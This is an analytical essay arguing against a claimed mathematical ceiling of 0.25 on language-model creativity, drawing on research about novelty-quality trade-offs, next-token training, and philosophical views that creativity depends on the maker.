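A language model can calculate next-token probabilities for any text, including one that a person wrote. Suppose we fed it Swift's essay and scored each word as E × N, with E = p and N = 1 − p, where p is the word's probability. No word could score above 0.25, because that is the maximum of p(1 − p). The essay's average couldn't exceed 0.25 either, and the same is true of any other poem, novel or essay.

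The ceiling results from the scoring method and would appear whether a person or a model did the writing. Cropley avoids it for people by giving a human masterpiece separate marks for novelty and effectiveness, whereas for a model's output he derives one mark from the other. Ukv makes a related point, that moving away from well-established solutions increases the risk of failure for anyone.

Cropley set out to judge products, and a definition based on products would have to give identical sentences the same score, whether a person or a program wrote them. The obvious defence of the derivation is that a novelist can choose an unlikely word because it works, whereas a language model relies only on probabilities. This defence has some merit, but it concerns how a text is produced.

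A language model could, at least in principle, write at the professional level. When it samples from its whole vocabulary at an ordinary temperature, every token has some chance of coming next, so every text has some chance of appearing, including texts as good as Jonathan Swift's. The chance might be hopelessly small, and Cropley could fairly compare the case to monkeys at typewriters. But that would be a claim about probability, which depends on the model and the number of attempts, and it wouldn't establish a mathematical ceiling.

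### Choosing among many attempts

If one in 1,000 of a model's stories is excellent by some standard, a single story will almost certainly not be. With 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%. James Lei, a chief executive whom Live Science interviewed about the paper, has something like this in mind when he calls creativity "generation plus selection against a purpose".

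This argument can't refute the formula on its own, because if no output can score above 0.25, the best of 5,000 can't either. But the argument becomes important if the limit may not apply strictly to every output, because the average quality of a model's work is then a poor guide to the best it can produce. It also weakens Cropley's contrast between the skilled writer who "occasionally" produces something original and effective and the LLM that "never will". In Simonton's view, people work in a similar way. Most of their ideas have a creativity close to zero, they have to accept more bad ideas to get more good ones, and they need a separate testing step to tell which are which.

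The difficulty is recognising the excellent story. If an editor picks it out, the result falls outside Cropley's claim, which excludes human help. A program could do it instead, but it would have to be very reliable. Among 5,000 stories we would expect about five excellent ones. A program that accepted all five but also wrongly accepted 1% of the rest would pass about 55 stories, and a story picked at random from those would have a 9% chance of being excellent. That chance rises to about 50% with an error rate of 0.1%, and to about 91% with 0.01%.

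This objection is strong where a program can check the work, as it can with a mathematical proof, and much weaker for fiction, where the model judging a story may share the tastes of the model that wrote it. Cropley's formula gives a proof the same ceiling as a short story.

Dave Raggett, who works on web standards at the World Wide Web Consortium, accepts that LLMs are limited to what is likely given their training data. In a message to a consortium mailing list, Raggett (2025) suggests that professional creativity might need slower, more deliberate thinking about "criteria other than likelihood", and that one AI agent might guide another. Schapiro and colleagues suggest something similar based on experiments. In the models they studied, the weights that help with varied answers overlap with those that help with factual questions, and changing the weights to make answers more varied lowered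 scores on a factual test by about three percentage points. If that is typical, they think it may be hard or even impossible to get the best of both in one step, and that it may be better to separate producing ideas from choosing among them.

This is about as good a case for Cropley's position as the evidence allows. It would mean that a model is limited when it has to be original and correct at the same time. But the remedy is to run existing models in several steps. Whether such a system counts as the "new architecture" Cropley asks for depends partly on how the term is defined. If it does, his prediction that today's design can't reach expert level becomes much less interesting, since anyone with access to a model can set up such a system.

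### What would make 0.25 the professional boundary

Even if the ceiling of 0.25 were correct, it couldn't be compared with professionals until someone had worked out what professionals score. As Ukv points out, the exact relation between effectiveness and novelty wouldn't matter much if the scores were in arbitrary units, but Cropley compares his result with an existing scale of human creativity, so the units have to be the same.

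It is hard to see how judges' scores and a model's probabilities could be comparable. A score of 0.5 for effectiveness means that a judge finds a story middling, while a probability of 0.5 for a word means that the word is expected to come next half the time. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1 but have little else in common. To put them on one scale, a researcher would need to have judges score amateur and professional work for novelty and effectiveness, find the score at which professional work typically begins, and show that a model's probabilities predict the scores those judges would give. The data on human performance that Cropley used, according to Dolan, might locate the boundary for human judges, but it would not connect their scores with the probabilities.

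The Four C model is also an awkward choice for a scale, because its levels differ in more than quality. Mini-c depends on what an idea means to the person who has it, and Big-C depends on how later generations judge the work. Vincent van Gogh had little recognition while he was alive, and his paintings' place in the model has changed since then even though the paintings are the same. A formula based only on the product would not capture that change.

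Cropley could say that he needs only a rough guide, and that professionals do on the whole produce better work than amateurs. I find that reasonable. A rough guide would be enough if the ceiling were far from the boundary between amateur and professional work. But he places the two at the same point, so a small shift in either would change whether a model can do professional work.

Another problem is that the press release links 0.25 to the "average human", while the abstract of *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* gives it as the professional boundary. It can hardly be both, because most people are not close to being professional writers or designers.

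Kim and Runco show how 0.25 could be an average. If originality and effectiveness are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the mean of their product is 0.25. The median is lower, at about 0.19, because a few high scores pull the mean up. About 59.7% of the products fall below the mean. This is close to the 60% of people whom Cropley calls below average in the University of South Australia release, but the release gives no source for the figure and the match may be a coincidence.

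If this is what he means by average, his two descriptions of 0.25 contradict each other. About 40% of people would score above 0.25, and if professional creativity also begins there, all of them are working at a professional level or better. Beghetto and Kaufman expect far fewer people to reach that level. Cropley could drop the word "average" and keep the professional boundary, but he would then need another reason to place it at 0.25.

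## Other mathematical accounts of creative limits

Other researchers have looked for mathematical limits on creativity, and some of their results are better supported than Cropley's figure of 0.25. None of them gives a single number that applies to every language model.

### Varshney's trade-off

Lav Varshney, the engineer who conceived IBM's recipe-inventing program Chef Watson, set out to find the limits of any creative system, "whether human, machine, or hybrid", according to the University of Illinois. In *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), he derives a trade-off between novelty and quality for combinatorial creativity, which means combining known parts into new things, as a cook combines ingredients.

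Varshney's (2017) lecture slides, *On Data-Driven Creativity*, list the assumptions. Everyone knows all the possible components from the start, and an artifact is any unordered selection of them. A set of existing artifacts serves as the inspiration. One function gives a new artifact's quality, and another gives how surprising it is to someone who knows the existing ones. A creative system, whether a chef or a program, is represented only by its probabilities of producing each possible artifact.

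The limit is a function, S(Q), which gives the highest average surprise that any system can achieve while its average quality stays at Q or above. S can't rise as Q rises, because a stricter demand for quality leaves fewer systems to choose from. This would hold for almost any definition of surprise. The theorem also gives the shape of the curve, which resembles the capacity-cost function in information theory. That function gives the most information a channel can carry under a given limit on a resource, such as transmitter power.

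The resemblance is closest when novelty means Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a new artifact changes an observer's picture of the field. Varshney, Pinel and colleagues (2013), in *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity*, define it as the relative entropy of the new picture from the old one. For a field with a few kinds of artifact, the formula is:

surprise = sum over all kinds of p(new) × ln[p(new) / p(old)]

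Here p(old) is a kind's share of the field before the new artifact appears, and p(new) is its share afterwards. The natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. The measure differs from surprisal, which depends only on how improbable the new artifact was. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) lists surprisal as another common choice.

Suppose a cook knows ten dishes, nine with ingredient A and one with ingredient B. A second B dish changes the shares from 90% and 10% to 9/11 and 2/11, or about 82% and 18%. The surprise is:

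(9/11) × ln(0.818/0.9) + (2/11) × ln(0.182/0.1) = −0.078 + 0.109 = 0.031 nats

Another A dish would change the shares only to 10/11 and 1/11, a surprise of about 0.0005 nats, so the B dish is about 65 times as surprising.

Suppose diners rate A dishes 0.9 for quality and B dishes 0.5. If the cook has to keep average quality above some level, the cook can put B on the menu only so often.

| Required average quality | Largest possible share of B dishes | Highest average surprise (nats) |
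|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.031 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 0.023 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.0005 |

The ratings are made up, and different ratings would give a different curve. If diners preferred B to A, the cook could serve B every time and get the highest quality and surprise together. Varshney's limit therefore allows a dish to excel at both, and forces a trade-off only where the most surprising artifacts are not also the best.

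The curve also moves as a field matures. If the cook had known 900 A dishes and 100 B dishes, one more B dish would give a surprise of only about 0.0000045 nats, almost 7,000 times less than before, although the proportions are the same. Varshney describes a mature field as one where people have already found the easiest ideas. The first dish with a new ingredient, however, has infinite surprise, because the formula divides by the ingredient's old share, which was zero. Varshney asks whether such additions are a different kind of creativity. The theorem can't be used to answer this, because it assumes a fixed list of components.

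S(Q) limits a system's average, so individual works can still be far better. Varshney also gives a version based on how often a system can exceed chosen thresholds for surprise and quality. This version is closer to the question of whether a language model could ever do professional work, but it would still give only a frequency for a particular field. The theorem covers people as well as machines, so it gives no reason to think that a professional could exceed a limit that a model could not.

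Chef Watson, an example of this approach, estimated a recipe's surprise from its ingredients and its pleasantness from the chemistry of their flavour compounds. One score therefore didn't determine the other, whereas setting N = 1 − E makes novelty depend entirely on effectiveness. The program could generate and rank thousands or millions of candidates, and in Varshney and colleagues' experience people then chose from the top ten. They thought earlier creative programs had failed mainly because they lacked this selection step. The painting program AARON, for instance, made 150 pictures a night, and its creator looked through them all to pick five.

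### Tests of the trade-off in language models

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro and colleagues interpret the correlation of −0.49 between originality and utility in their models' answers as the kind of trade-off Varshney predicts. The correlation is compatible with Varshney's theorem but is weak evidence for it, because a limit on the best possible combination of novelty and quality doesn't determine how the two vary among ordinary answers, most of which may be well short of the limit.

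*Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025), which Varshney co-wrote, reports a more direct test. The researchers built an artificial network of concepts, with a letter labelling each link, and trained small language models on it. They asked the models for a route from one concept to another that used certain letters and avoided others. Routes scored higher for novelty if they were longer or used rarer letters. A route that broke any rule scored zero for utility, and otherwise utility increased with the number of rules satisfied. The creativity score was novelty multiplied by utility, as in Cropley's formula, but the researchers measured the two separately.

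They trained models of about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models trained with more computing power had higher creativity scores. But at all three sizes, the novelty of the routes tended to fall as the number of rules rose, and this trade-off was no better in the larger models. The researchers conclude that the result casts doubt on the long-term creative potential of language models in their current form.

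That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. Each extra rule excludes some routes, so even a perfect route-finder might give less novel answers as the rules accumulated. The largest model was also tiny compared with the leading models of 2025, which had many billions of parameters. The experiment supports a persistent trade-off, but the total score kept rising with model size, and the results don't indicate a level at which it would stop.

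### Learning one token at a time

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different weakness, which lies in how models learn. Its example is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The answer comes last, but the riddle's writer must have thought of it first, because it is the only reason to ask about shoes and spies together. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict each token from the ones before it, which is a poor way to learn this sort of planning.

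The researchers tested the idea with four small tasks.

| Task | What the model has to produce | What it loosely resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two items, followed by a "parent" that both connect to | Wordplay and analogies |
| Triangle discovery | Three items that all connect to one another | Crosswords, or finding feedback loops in a body of knowledge |
| Circle construction | A shuffled list of links that forms a loop in the right order | Designing a puzzle or a plot |
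| Line construction | A shuffled list of links that forms a chain in the right order | The same |

A model's score is the share of its outputs that are valid, new and not repeats of one another. If 60 out of 100 outputs are valid, 40 of those are copies from the training data, and 5 of the remaining 20 are repeats, the score is 15%. Because nobody has to judge whether an output is creative, this method avoids many of the problems of measuring creativity in stories.

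In sibling discovery, the easy method is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. But the training examples list the parent last, so the model can predict it from the two children before it, without learning to choose a parent first. As a result, the model has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are about 100,000 pairs to learn, whereas the easy method requires about 1,000 links between parents and children.

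Putting the parent first would solve the problem for this task. The other three tasks have no such solution, because each part of the answer depends on all the others.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods that make a model learn several tokens together. In "teacherless" training, the model predicts the whole answer without seeing the earlier correct tokens. Adding this to the ordinary training of Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, raised its scores on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks. The other method, a diffusion model, starts with a blank sequence and fills it in over several rounds. It scored up to five times as high as an ordinary model of similar size. Much of the improvement came from copying less of the training data.

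Gemma still generated its answers one token at a time after teacherless training, so the change in training alone made its output more original without making it incoherent. This is evidence against Cropley's view that the way a model generates text sets the limit on its creativity, though Gemma may have started far below any such limit.

The researchers also tried putting a string of random, meaningless characters before each training example, then giving the model a new string for each answer. With the strings, the models produced varied and original answers even under greedy decoding. Without them, the 2-billion-parameter model scored close to zero even when sampling at random. The researchers suggest that a random string may help a model settle on one idea at the start, without having to keep many possible ideas open at every step. They say they don't fully understand the effect.

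This result fits poorly with a theory that measures novelty by how improbable each token is. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the token to which it assigns the highest probability, yet the complete answer can be one that never appeared in training. The variety comes from the random string, which the model receives before it generates the answer.

Nagarajan and colleagues caution that the new answers in their experiments were of the same kind as the training examples, a much simpler form of novelty than people expect from an author, and they compare their tasks to little-c creativity. The advantage of multi-token training should shrink with more data, since an ordinary model can eventually learn the pairs. In some tasks, even the best method produced too little variety. A trial on news summaries found only a slight gain in variety for the larger models, and not in every case.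 The experiments leave out reinforcement learning and models that reason in text before answering. The results show that next-token training is inefficient for learning certain kinds of planning, but they don't set a maximum for what a model can learn.

### Variety and false statements

Other results in learning theory concern the conflict between variety and truth. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a model whose probabilities match its training data well must sometimes state falsehoods. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, its error rate must be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the data. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that an algorithm given examples of an unknown language can eventually produce an endless series of new, valid sentences, provided the language is on a known list of possibilities, which may be infinite. But their method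 may cover only a small part of the language. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas then showed that for many such lists, a broad class of generators can't cover every valid sentence without also producing invalid ones.

Creative work rarely requires full coverage. A novelist needs one good plot, even if there are whole genres the novelist could never write. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result allows an endless supply of output that is both new and valid, which is the opposite of a cap, although validity is a much lower standard than quality.

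In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a broader proof that errors are inevitable. They put all possible models in one numbered list and all possible questions in another. They then define a set of "correct" answers that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. The proof applies to any computable method, whatever its architecture. But it shows only that no model can be right about everything, and a writer or scientist can be wrong about many things and still produce excellent work.

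Mohsin and colleagues also list higher temperature as a cause of false statements, since it is known to increase errors along with variety. Such errors matter more in factual writing than in fiction, where invention is expected.

### Surprise that fits

Cropley's ceiling holds only if fitting words are also expected ones. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, argue that in good writing a fitting choice can be unexpected, because it can be very unlikely to someone who doesn't know the story and almost inevitable to someone who does.

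One of their examples is a scene in the film *L.A. Confidential* in which a detective insults a woman in a bar because he takes her for a prostitute who has had surgery to look like a film star. She turns out to be the star herself. Few viewers would predict the mistake, but it makes sense given what the film has already introduced: a prostitution ring that deals in lookalikes, a detective who knows nothing about Hollywood, and a partner who enjoys a public scene too much to warn him.

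Zou and Xu express this with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

X is the writer's choice, and Y is everything that constrains it, including character, plot, style and theme. H(X) is a reader's uncertainty about the choice before knowing the constraints, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning them. Random text has a high H(X), but knowing the constraints doesn't make it easier to predict, so H(X) − H(X|Y) is close to zero.

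The formula averages over many possible choices, but the same idea applies to a single word. The table gives made-up probabilities for words that could follow "The cat sat on the". The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first.

| Ending | Probability without the story | Probability with the story | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mat", in a simple bedtime story | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
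| "wrench", in a story with no reason for one | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "evidence", in a comedy about a police cat | 0.001 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

"Evidence" gains the most because it is unlikely in general but very likely in this story. If effectiveness were the word's probability given the story, and novelty were one minus its probability without the story, the word would score 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.90. Cropley gets a maximum of 0.25 because he uses the same probability to calculate both effectiveness and novelty.

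A language model can also use the story, and in a comedy about a police cat it may well give "evidence" a high probability. Inventing the police cat is harder, and Zou and Xu's account makes large decisions like this especially important because each one constrains much of what comes later.

Mutual information has an upper limit that rises with the number of possible choices. With 1,000 choices, the limit is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

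Zou and Xu's formula doesn't imply their claim that when the constraints leave almost no uncertainty, the choice automatically becomes surprising to an outsider. "Paris" is almost certain to follow "The capital of France is", with or without further context, so both uncertainties are close to zero and so is the mutual information. Zou and Xu would answer that they mean the full set of constraints, and that formulaic work satisfies only some of them. Their example is the nineteenth-century "well-made play", with its tidy plot and hollow characters. It is plausible that few obvious choices satisfy every demand of a good story, but this claim about literature needs its own evidence.

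Their evidence so far is limited. They used token probabilities from a small model, Qwen1.5-7B, to compare 20 literary passages with deliberately worsened versions. The original had higher mutual information in all 20 pairs, which would happen about once in a million times if each version were equally likely to score higher. This shows that the measure can distinguish good prose from damaged prose. Distinguishing professional writing from competent amateur writing would be a harder test, and more relevant to Cropley's argument.

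Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) also connect surprise with usefulness. They define a creative outcome as "implausible utility", the product of how useful something is and how much people learn from it, which depends mainly on how surprising it is. The surprise can be that the thing works at all. A bridge design that experts expected to collapse would score high on both usefulness and learning if it stood up. Neither this definition nor Zou and Xu's implies that a fitting choice must be familiar, so neither supports a fixed cap.

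### Measuring novelty and quality separately

A simpler way to look for a ceiling is to measure originality and quality in actual output and then combine the scores. Padmakumar and colleagues combined them using the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two scores divided by their sum. Like multiplication, it gives zero if either score is zero. If originality and quality always added up to 1, as in Cropley's equation, the harmonic mean could never exceed 0.5.

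The best outputs easily exceeded that. With four-word sequences, the top 10% of single lines of poetry written by the post-trained OLMo model had an average harmonic mean of 0.83, which implies an average product of at least 0.69. The top 10% of human-written lines had an average harmonic mean of 0.73. With six-word sequences, the human lines scored slightly higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.95 for the model.

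These figures show that Cropley's formula doesn't describe output on this scale. He would need a different measure of novelty, and a reason for preferring it other than that it produces the ceiling. The figures don't show that a small model writes better poetry than people, because another AI model judged the quality, and a single line contains so few four-word sequences that it can be entirely "original" without much imagination.

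The same study also suggests why a ceiling might seem to exist. As the researchers raised the temperature of one model, the combined score rose and then fell, much like the curve of E(1 − E). Someone who tested only that model might mistake its peak for a limit on all models, but a larger model could have a higher peak. In the story task, quality rose from 0.61 with OLMo's 1-billion-parameter version to 0.77 with its 7-billion-parameter version, while originality for five-word sequences hardly changed (0.38 and 0.37).

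Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, multiply novelty by quality. They credit the idea to Padmakumar and colleagues, although the earlier paper used the harmonic mean. They measure novelty as the share of four-word sequences that are missing from a large collection of text, and they score quality separately for each type of task. They mainly propose paying special attention to quality on the most novel material. On one creative-writing test, model rankings based on each of the two most novel fifths of the material correlated moderately with public preferences (0.33 and 0.39). The correlations for the other three fifths were between 0.06 and 0.15.

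They also tested ten variants of methods that might make models more creative. The table shows average results for some of them. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Quality | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Excluding very unlikely tokens (min-p sampling) | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Prompting for broad ideas, then narrowing them | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
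| Doubling the temperature | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The sums don't exceed 1 and the best product is almost exactly 0.25, which fits Cropley's argument, but the match is probably a coincidence of scale. Counting longer word sequences would raise the novelty scores, as it did for OLMo, and push the sums past 1. The products in the table also come from multiplying averages, which hides any individual answers that scored well on both measures.

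The pattern across methods is better evidence for a trade-off. Min-p sampling improved quality on the most novel quarter of the material by 17.7% but reduced overall novelty by 16.3%. Most of the other methods did the reverse, and none of them improved both quality on unusual material and novelty on familiar material. These results came from open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, however, and Wang and colleagues report that stronger commercial models had higher quality on the unusual material.

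Better models may not improve equally at every kind of creativity. *CreativeBench* (2026) scores correctness and novelty separately on difficult problems. The strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved fewer than 60% on the first attempt. It was better than other models at combining known ideas but slightly worse at exploratory creativity, which often means abandoning the usual kind of solution. The researchers think the benefits of scale diminish quickly when a task requires a leap to something to which the model assigns a low probability. This is close to Cropley's intuition and gives it a more promising basis than his formula does, because later models can be tested to see whether the weakness persists.

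## The view that creativity depends on the maker

Cropley's formula, Varshney's limit and the separate measurements of novelty and quality all score what a system produces. Many psychologists and philosophers think such scores cannot show whether something is creative, because that depends on how and why its maker made it.

Cropley deliberately judges the product rather than its maker. He and two co-authors wrote in 2022 that nobody should require a computer to reproduce human attitudes and dispositions, according to *How Does Narrow AI Impact Human Creativity?* (2024), a review that draws heavily on his work. The psychologist Teresa Amabile takes the same approach. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong quote her in *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) as saying that judges "shouldn't need to know where a product came from".

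This approach is hard to stick to. The 2024 review calls novel and effective products "the bottom line", but denies that the image generator DALL-E 2 is creative. The reviewers asked it for an oil painting, in the style of the *Mona Lisa*, of a bored young woman scrolling through her phone, and accepted that the picture appeared both novel and effective. But they objected that DALL-E 2 works only when a person gives it a prompt, and that the person also defines the problem and chooses the best result. A score for the picture alone would not reflect this dependence on a person.

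### Artificial creativity and pseudo-creativity

Runco, who co-wrote the 2012 article on the standard definition, now thinks the definition needs more conditions. In *Review of: "The Hard Problems of AI"*, Runco (2025) argues that the definition is "too liberal" if AI can produce original and effective things. He would add authenticity, meaning honest expression of a self, and intentionality, meaning mindful choice. He calls what AI produces "artificial creativity", by analogy with artificial intelligence, but suggests that "pseudo-creativity" may be more accurate.

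Earlier psychologists, including David Cropley's co-author A. J. Cropley, used "pseudo-creativity" for work that looks creative but comes from a process with some other aim, such as fame or shock. The term doesn't suit AI very well. Runco says pseudo-creative work may be original but lacks effectiveness, whereas the output that led him to revise the definition seemed to have both. In a 2023 abstract, he distinguished pseudo-creativity from "artificial creativity" and preferred the second term for AI. It is the better label because it leaves open how good the output is.

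Runco's argument is circular if it stops there, because AI's success shows that the definition is too broad only if we already know that AI isn't creative. He therefore needs to show that human creativity involves something machines lack. Besides authenticity and intentionality, he names intrinsic motivation (doing something for its own sake) and problem finding (noticing or reformulating a problem before trying to solve it). He accepts that AI can generate hypotheses, but says it does so only when prompted.

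Creative people don't always meet these conditions either. A ghostwriter can write an inventive speech that expresses someone else's convictions, and Michelangelo painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling because a pope commissioned it. Runco could fairly reply that Michelangelo found his own problems within the commission. That makes problem finding a more promising condition than authenticity, since an unoriginal diary entry can be authentic.

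Runco also has a practical reason for caring about process. If one student hands in a polished assignment written by a chatbot and another hands in a rougher one that shows independent thinking, a teacher who looks only at the product will give the higher mark to the wrong student. Similarly, describing how a submarine moves through water won't teach anyone to swim. These are good reasons for teachers and psychologists to study process. But the polished assignment may still be original and effective, even if the student deserves no credit for it.

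### Intention and luck

The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over paints in a studio. The paints spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original painting. Gaut says the person wasn't creative, because the painting was pure luck. Many philosophers conclude that creativity requires intentional agency, which Pearson and colleagues define as acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes add that calling people creative praises them, and that praise makes sense only for people who are responsible for what they did.

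In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard accepts that what AI makes may count as novel and valuable, but argues that AI lacks agency and the curiosity that creativity requires. In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) accepts that following rules can be creative, but only when an agent does it, and argues that generative AI merely models some functions of agency.

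However, Gaut's example concerns the person, while Cropley scores the painting. Cropley could consistently call the painting creative while denying that the person who spilled the paint was creative.

A language model's output isn't an accident like the spilled paint, either. In a passage that Pearson and colleagues quote, the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan compares a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord, whose strings harmonise when someone strums them. He thinks experience and genes have "tuned" the songwriter Neil Young in a similar way, so a song can come from his subconscious without being intended or a fluke.

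Pearson and colleagues add that a single success could be a fluke. They define creativity as an ability to produce novel and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. Intention is good evidence of that ability, but so is a long record of success. They would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces.

*Human Creativity and AI* (2025) defends the role of intention by suggesting that intentions may be unconscious, so a song that nobody planned may still involve them. But anyone who credits Young with unconscious intentions then needs a reason not to credit a network with them too.

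### Experience and origin

Holyoak (2025), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, gives experience a larger role. He is a cognitive psychologist and published poet, and he compared one of his own poems with one by GPT-5. Both poems started from a dying prince's line in the television series *The Leopard* about searching the ashes of his mistakes for a little happiness.

Holyoak was 75, and his house had burned down two months before he saw the episode. He had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of his town. Within minutes of seeing the episode, he decided to write "The Sifter", about an ageing mind searching its memories, but the poem took him three and a half months. He couldn't see how to fit scraps of memory into formal verse. Then sea grass swaying off a Swedish island reminded him of classical Chinese poetry, and he decided to alternate rhymed stanzas with short,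 bare ones. He put the sea grass into the poem, along with the first look his newborn son had given him 15 years earlier. GPT-5 began to produce its poem, mostly in rhymed couplets, about 15 seconds after he asked.

Two poets who weren't told which poem was GPT-5's both identified it. One found it "pretty unoriginal and bland". This is weak evidence about quality, since there was only one pair of poems, GPT-5 was given only one prompt, and two people guessing independently would both be right a quarter of the time.

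Holyoak's main argument doesn't depend on the poets' verdict. He accepts that a better model, with suitable training, might have produced "The Sifter", but he would still call the result fake. He contrasts a shoe, which is anything that protects a foot in the right way, with a footprint, which only a foot can make. In his view, art is partly like the footprint because its point is to express the emotions or perspective of a real person.

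Origin clearly matters for some texts. After a shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent its students a condolence email with a note that ChatGPT had helped write it, and students were upset. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) suggests that they expected personal attention as well as comforting words. But their complaint was about sincerity, and people don't usually judge condolences by how creative they are. A poem may likewise mean less to readers who learn that nobody lived through what it describes, but it is still just as original and well written.

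Holyoak limits his claim to the arts. He says people would welcome a cure for cancer whether a person or a machine found it, and that in many fields the product is what matters. His objection therefore does not apply to much of what Cropley studies as a professor of engineering innovation.

### Creation as personal change

Amit Zoran, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is more interested in what creating does to the creator. His *AI & Society* paper, "More than we can make: Generative AI, artistic forms, and artistic becoming" (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli study says AI is not killing art*), centres on the "decoupling thesis". In this thesis, artists used to need years of practice to make sophisticated work, and those years also changed how they saw the world, but AI now lets people have the work without the change (Neuroscience News, *Why AI Cannot Replace the Transformative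 Power of Human Creativity*, 2026). People can share finished works, but Zoran says the change "can only be undergone" (quoted in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, 2026).

Zoran sets aside whether AI output counts as art. He also assumes that the output can be sophisticated, so his thesis does not support the claim that AI creativity is capped below the professional level. If models could only produce amateur work, people would still need years of practice to make anything better.

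There is some evidence that people lose skills or learn less when AI does part of the work. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After AI assistance became routine, their detection rate without AI for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. In another study, programmers who learned a new software library with AI scored about 17% lower on a test of understanding, although some ways of using AI preserved learning. Neither study measured artistic growth.

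Psychologists at the University of Essex ran a study closer to Zoran's subject. SmarterArticles' *AI Helped You Make It* (2026) reports that they asked 651 people to think of one thing they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and to rate from 1 to 7 whether each "contains love". Work made alone averaged 5.60, and work made with AI averaged 3.92. The AI-assisted work also felt less authentic to its makers, and the difference in love statistically explained about 55% of the difference in authenticity. But people may choose to work alone on the projects they care about most, which could account for some of the difference. The ratings also describe the makers' feelings, and a reader might judge the works differently.

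### Recombination

Several people Live Science interviewed about Cropley's paper made similar points about experience. Jack Shaw, an e-commerce strategist, said that models lack intent, lived context and anything at stake. Alesha Brown, who runs publishing and production companies, said that no LLM has a childhood trauma or risks its relationships to tell a story. She called this an argument about "agency and depth", and said it didn't prove that AI could never match people.

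Iliya Rybchin, an AI consultant, replied that people also create by recombining what they have absorbed, as novelists do with books they have read and chefs with food they have tasted. *Originality and the Future of Copyright in an Age of Generative AI* (2023) makes a more scholarly version of this argument, describing the lone genius as a Romantic fiction that hides how much every creative work owes to earlier culture and technology. It compares a conventional painting with the musician David Guetta's use of AI and finds that other people contribute to both, to different degrees.

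Holyoak's account of his own poem is good evidence for this reply. He took the theme from a television series, remembered a line by Leonard Cohen that compares poetry to ash, and borrowed a style from Chinese poems. When he needed a rhyme for "rake", he found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, which led him to "last year's first snowflake", an image of something beautiful that nobody can recover. The image came from his search for a rhyme rather than from his experience of snow, and he notes that it never snows where he lives.

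Language models can do something similar. Holyoak cites research by Lindsey and colleagues, which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates possible rhymes at the start of a line and then writes towards one of them.

But this doesn't show that people and models recombine things in the same way, or equally well. Aru (2024) concludes that their products can be similar while the internal processes differ. Rybchin's claim that "the entity with the most dots wins" also overlooks the need to combine ideas and choose among the results. A library contains more ideas than any novelist but can't do either. When Holyoak was choosing a rhyme for "sifter", he rejected "drifter" as too obvious and used "laughter", an imperfect rhyme that he liked better.

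Runco suggests in *The Misleading Definition of Creativity Suggested by AI* (2025) that AI finds new possibilities in existing information and doesn't create them. This doesn't clearly distinguish a model from a poet who finds words in a rhyming dictionary. If "finding" means copying, researchers can check for it by comparing a model's output with its training text, and Padmakumar and colleagues' results show that much of a model's wording is new.

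### Moving the goalposts

Paul DeMott, chief technology officer of a marketing company, told Live Science that critics redefine creativity whenever machines meet the old standard. His example was the argument that creating something isn't the same as being creative, which Cropley had made in almost those words. The criticism is unfair to Cropley, who may have meant only that a product must also be novel and effective, a requirement much older than ChatGPT.

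The charge is fairer against Runco, who proposed his update in 2023, after AI output had begun to seem original and effective. But the demand for intention or feeling is older than that. The neuroscientist Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and Gaut published his paint example in 2010. A late revision can also be reasonable, because psychologists who studied only people could take intention for granted and leave it out of their definition.

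Runco makes the opposite accusation, that commercial and political interests are loosening the definition. He points out that Microsoft has invested well over $10 billion in AI and that companies profit if people think their products are creative. Pearson and colleagues, who want a definition that includes AI, report that the phrase "creative AI" has become more common in books and news, though they concede that some of those uses may deny that AI is creative. Neither changing usage nor commercial motives can show which definition is better.

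### Definitions and evidence

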